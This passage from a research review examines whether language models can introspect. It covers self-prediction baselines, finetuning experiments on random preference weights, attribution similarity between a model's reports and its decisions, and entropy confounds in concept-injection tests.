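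A probe like this is a stronger baseline than the mode. Suppose half the number sequences in a test contain only even numbers and half only odd ones, and the target continues 90% of them with a number of the same kind. Its answers are half even and half odd, so the mode baseline is 50% and entropy matching has nothing to correct. A model that predicts itself with 85% accuracy then appears to beat that baseline by 35 points. But a rule that always predicts the same kind of number as the last one in the prompt is right 90% of the time, with no information from inside the model.

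The mode baseline uses only the overall shares p(y), while the probe estimates p(y|x) from the surface of the prompt. A predictor that beats the mode baseline is using some information about the prompt. Its score suggests privileged access only if it also beats the best prediction an outsider could make from the prompt.

Cross-prediction already provides a baseline of this kind. When GPT-4o learns to predict Llama from thousands of examples, it can use much subtler cues than a linear probe can. Singh and colleagues ran their probes only on labels derived from hidden states, so we don't know how a probe would do on Binder and colleagues' questions. It might do well on ethical choices and badly on lists of countries. Beating the probe would be only a first step, because a better outside predictor might find cues the probe misses.

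### Stored descriptions and random preferences

A stored description of the model's own behaviour cannot easily explain accurate predictions on single prompts, because it would have to include details like "after Portugal, I say Somalia". Also, when GPT-4o's behaviour changed, its predictions changed to match, even though it had not been trained on descriptions of the new behaviour. A stored description could more plausibly explain a model's reports about its general tendencies.

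Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models have useful information about themselves beyond such a description. They gave models a record of their measured behaviour in some situations and asked them to predict their behaviour in others. The predictions correlated with the behaviour at 0.19 on average, while Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28. Models also predicted themselves no better from their own record than from another model's. The record was useful, but the models apparently had no extra information that helped them interpret it.

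Plunkett and colleagues designed an experiment in which models could not guess the answers from common sense. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make: Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Every option has five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character gives each attribute a random weight w between −100 and 100 and chooses the option with the higher score,

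score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

where a₁ to a₅ are the option's attributes on a common scale. The researchers finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.

They then had the models make new choices for each character and used a regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models did not state a choice in those conversations, so they could not infer the weights from one.

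| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the model's choices and the intended weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Original model's reports and the finetuned model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Finetuned model's reports and its own weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Most people prefer high ceilings, but Macbeth is equally likely to prefer low ones, so a model that reports common preferences should do no better than chance. The original models' scores confirm this. They also rule out the possibility that the finetuned models kept enough of their old preferences to guess from. The design also removes the advantage of low entropy, because the weights are spread evenly over the whole range and a constant answer does not correlate with them.

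For the last row, the researchers trained each model on correct reports for 50 characters, tested it on the other 50, and then swapped the groups. The improvement therefore can't come from memorising the tested weights. This training also made the models better at reporting preferences they had before any finetuning.

The experiment does not rule out that the models report a stored description. While learning to choose small condos for Macbeth, a model may also learn the fact that Macbeth likes small condos and later repeat it. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. An outsider who knew only the intended weights would do better than the models did, reaching the correlations in the first row, 0.84 and 0.87, without any access to the model. The 5,000 training choices contain much of the information about those weights, so under Binder and colleagues' definition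 an accurate report might not be introspective.

### Do reports and decisions have the same cause?

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) separates two requirements for introspection. A report is faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if the process that produces the behaviour also causes the report. Self-prediction scores measure only faithfulness.

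The researchers repeated the random-weights experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family, whose networks they could examine. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to decide well before it could accurately report how it decided. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although it had never trained on reports. Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to decide well but did not become accurate reporters. In two of them, reports ended up negatively correlated with choices, which the researchers cannot explain.

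To compare the two versions, they trained small sets of added weights, called adapters, on top of each. Each adapter learned one new character's preferences. This gave 32 pairs of models that decided equally well, but only the models built on the later version reported accurately. The researchers then gradually raised each adapter from zero to full strength and estimated how much each of its parts contributed to the change in output, once for decisions and once for reports. They measured the cosine similarity between these two sets of contributions, which they call attribution similarity. It is 1 if decisions and reports depend on the same parts in the same proportions, and 0 if the two patterns have nothing in common.

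The average was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.16 to 0.36). In the accurate reporters, layer 38 contributed most to both reports and decisions. In the inaccurate ones, layer 38 contributed most to reports, but layer 49 contributed most to decisions. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured the effect on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the full effect.

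These results suggest that the accurate models use the same stored preference to decide and to report. If so, a stored description can be grounded. For example, the model might use the stored fact that Macbeth likes small condos when it chooses a condo for him. The description would still not meet Singh and colleagues' second condition, because the model might represent it only as a fact about Macbeth.

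The evidence has an important weakness. All the accurate models were derived from one version of Qwen3 and all the inaccurate ones from another, so some other difference between the versions could have caused the gap. The scores also overlap too much to classify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be giving correct reports for the wrong reasons.

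Researchers could apply the same method to self-prediction by comparing the parts of Llama that produce "Somalia" with the parts that predict "o". If Llama predicts "o" by simulating itself, the two sets of parts would overlap heavily. But they would also overlap heavily if the hypothetical question is only a rephrased prompt, so a large overlap would not rule out that objection.

Naphade and colleagues used their ethical dilemmas to look for a mechanism behind self-prediction. They compared the probabilities a model gave the two possible actions when it answered immediately, when it answered after step-by-step reasoning, and when it predicted what it would answer after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned answers than its immediate answers were, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

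Entropy could explain this too. If the reasoned answer is 60/40 and the immediate one is 90/10, the divergence is 0.45 bits. A predictor that always outputs 50/50 has a divergence of only 0.03 bits, although it uses no information about the dilemma. The question about future reasoning may have helped just by making the model less confident. Comparing the model's predictions with a fixed 50/50 guess would test this.

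In Qwen3 32B, the prediction and the immediate answer diverged at layer 60 in a sample dilemma. At that layer, the prediction drew on a wider range of earlier tokens, which Naphade and colleagues call attention diffusion. Replacing the immediate answer's attention pattern with the prediction's reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the two. Attention was also more spread out for predictions in the other dilemmas. They conjecture that this leads the model to consider a dilemma more broadly, as it would when reasoning step by step. This is a plausible explanation of how the prompt changes the answer, but it leaves most of the change unexplained and does not show that the model uses information about itself. A prompt that asks the model to consider the dilemma carefully, without mentioning its future answer, might have the same effect.

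Their other experiment shows how self-prediction might arise without special training. They finetuned Qwen3 8B to use words chosen at random from a list of 50 as the first or second word of its responses to 500 questions. The model then became better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which it had not been trained on. Because the words were random, the model could not have guessed them by common sense. But the researchers restricted its answers to words from the list, so it could have succeeded by producing the word it had learned to associate with the prompt, regardless of what it was asked about that prompt.

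### Entropy in concept-injection tests

Concept injection tests access to internal states more directly. Researchers add a vector that represents a concept, such as oceans, to a model's hidden states and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Lindsey found that Claude models sometimes detect the injection and name the concept. But the injection may also disturb the model's choice between "yes" and "no".

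*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) measured this in Llama 3.1 8B using the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", which equals the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". The difference was −3.96 without an injection, and a strong injection in the earliest layer raised it by 3.19. If "yes" and "no" were the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" would rise from 2% to 32% and the entropy from 0.13 to 0.90 bits. The same injection raised the difference by 3.22 for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two effects had a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength, so the apparent detection was just a general shift toward "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same problem in small open models, but notes that it may not affect larger ones such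 as Claude Opus 4.

Agastya Sridharan extended this design to 14 open models in an online post, *Introspection or entropy?*. On average, injection shifted answers to unrelated factual questions as much as answers to questions about injected thoughts, although individual models differed widely in both directions. He also asked questions whose correct answer is "yes", such as whether the Earth is round, and injection pushed several models toward "no", which a general preference for "yes" cannot explain. Sridharan proposes that injection makes models less certain of whatever they would have answered, which raises the entropy of the answer. He notes that this still needs a direct test, because he measured only the balance between "yes" and "no".

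Lindsey used unrelated questions as a control and found no increase in "yes" answers. Sridharan objects that counting answers can miss a large shift in the model's logits. If the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" rises from −10 to −6, the probability of "yes" increases only from 0.005% to 0.25%, whereas the same rise from −2 to 2 increases it from 12% to 88%.

An injection that is still active while the model answers can also make it name the right concept just by making that word more likely. *Latent Introspection* (2026) avoids this by injecting the concept earlier in the conversation and stopping the injection before the question. The probability of "yes" still rose from about 0.8% to 39.9%. What the model had stored about the earlier text must have affected its answer, though this figure alone does not distinguish detection from a lasting shift toward "yes".

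Singh and colleagues tested another explanation, that models notice only that something is unusual. In some trials they injected nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these trials as injections. The models still could not reliably tell these trials from real injections when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer.

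Asking a model *where* an injection occurred avoids the bias toward "yes". Hahami and colleagues' Llama model, which had failed the yes-or-no test, identified which of ten sentences had received the injection with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 10% for chance. This is better evidence that a model can report something about its internal state, but the task may be easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) ran a version with nine sentences on OLMo 3 32B. Early in the model's training, a linear probe could read the location from its hidden states with 98.3% accuracy, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of training, the model's answers were 89.6% accurate. Even before training, when the weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. An injection therefore leaves a trace that is easy to find, and a model that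 learns to report this trace may still be unable to report anything else about its own computation.
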